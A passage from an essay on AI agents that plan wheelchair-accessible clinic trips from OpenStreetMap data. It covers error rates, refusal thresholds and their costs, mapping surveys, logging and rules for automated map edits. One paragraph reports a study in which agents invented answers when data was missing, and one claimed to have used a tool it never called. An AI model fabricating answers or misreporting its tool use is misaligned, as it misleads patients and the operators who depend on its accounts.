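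These figures are much too pessimistic for a simple lookup. The reference solutions average about 12 steps, and one wrong column counts as a failure. The tested models were also not the newest, and the researchers left out Claude Fable 5 because it wrote the reference solutions. But planning a step-free route combines several layers of data, so the operator should add the agent's own error rate to that of the records.

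Agents may do worse when they search over longer distances. *EVGeoQA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find charging stations near a second place the driver wanted to visit, such as a café. In Hangzhou, the average score for an agent's first two suggestions fell from 53% for stations within 10 km to 35% with no distance limit. The data came from China's state grid company and a commercial map, so this isn't evidence about OpenStreetMap. The models were also older, but if current agents have the same weakness, it would matter most where clinics are far apart.

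Some agents also invent an answer when the data doesn't contain one. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares two ways of training agents to use map tools. Agents that learned by imitating examples made up an answer to every question with missing information, and one reported using a tool it had never called. Agents that learned by trial and reward sometimes refused and sometimes guessed.

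One proposed remedy is to make the agent refuse when the data is insufficient. Subramanian and Jain found no field tests of such safeguards and propose ten controls. They class only two as established practice, both from conventional map analysis. These are checking whether a result changes when the analyst draws the areas differently and measuring errors area by area. The other eight, including refusal, are untested, so an operator has no published failure rate to rely on and has to run its own trial.

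### One threshold for every region

A single limit on *q* sounds fair, but its effects differ greatly between regions. Take 1,000 requests in each of the two cities, at an hour when the clinics are closed and the agent can't phone. In the well-mapped city, 950 requests concern records below the 17% limit, and 2% of those records are wrong. In the poorly mapped city only 400 do, and 12.5% of those are wrong. In both cities, a quarter of the records above the limit are wrong. These numbers are illustrative too, with each successful trip worth $20 and each failed one costing $100:

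| Policy | Refused | Successful trips | Trips that end at steps | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mapped city, 17% limit | 50 | 931 | 19 | $16,720 |
| Poorly mapped city, 17% limit | 600 | 350 | 50 | $2,000 |
| Poorly mapped city, no limit | 0 | 800 | 200 | −$4,000 |

The argument for using the same limit everywhere is that a flight of steps does the same harm in any city, and nobody should face a greater risk because few volunteers live nearby. A single limit is also easy to audit. But patients in the poorly mapped city get 12 times as many refusals, and the trips the agent does book there still fail more often, because the limit caps the risk of each record without making the average risk equal across cities.

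The argument for a looser limit is that refusals also do harm. If the patient's only alternative is to go without treatment, a successful visit might be worth $50 instead of $20, which raises the limit *B*/(*B* + *L*) to 33%. Accepting every request in the poorly mapped city would then be worth $20,000, compared with $12,500 under the old limit. This is a good reason to vary the limit with the patient's alternatives, but poor mapping alone doesn't justify accepting more errors. Since the patient bears the risk, the agent should also explain it and let the patient decide.

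Paying local people to visit the clinics improves the records themselves. If the poorly mapped city has 400 clinics and each visit costs $20, a survey costs $8,000. If the survey made the records as good as the other city's, the net value of 1,000 requests would rise from $2,000 to $16,720, and the survey would pay for itself after about 540 requests. The city would need repeat visits as entrances change. An operator may also hesitate to pay for open data that its competitors can use, which is a reason to share the cost with them or with the health service. This is the only one of the three policies that reduces both refusals and failed trips, so an operator that earns money in a poorly mapped region should contribute to it.

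### Logs, corrections and automated edits

An operator can check its estimates only if it records them. Besides the facts behind each booking, the agent's log should include the estimated chance of error *q*, the checks the agent made and what the passenger found. If the agent estimated 3% for a group of clinics and 8% of the trips failed, its *q* was too low. The operator should compare these figures by district because, as Subramanian and Jain explain, map errors cluster in places with poor coverage and a citywide average can hide them. Refusals by district also show where to pay for mapping first.

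Such a log is sensitive because a list of someone's clinic visits can reveal an illness. Subramanian and Jain found no settled way to keep detailed logs while protecting privacy. One compromise is to delete the passenger's identity soon after the trip and keep only the clinic, the record's version and the outcome.

When a passenger reports steps, the operator should stop relying on the tag at once and then report the error to OpenStreetMap. The complaints about the North Carolina bridge and the Mount Fromme trail suggest that an operator shouldn't assume a report has led to a correction. OpenStreetMap lets people leave a note at a location for mappers to investigate, but the note itself doesn't change the data.

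An agent should take more care when it edits the map. OpenStreetMap's rules require anyone who plans automated edits to document them and discuss them with the community first, and mappers may revert edits that skip this step. Wikipedia and Wikidata require approval for bots. Subramanian and Jain warn that AI-generated material can make authoritative and synthetic map data harder to tell apart once a system writes it back into a database. If an agent guessed from a photograph that the clinic had no steps and entered wheelchair=yes, a second agent might treat that guess as a mapper's observation. The agent should instead pass on the passenger's report with its date, so that a local mapper can check the door before changing the tag.
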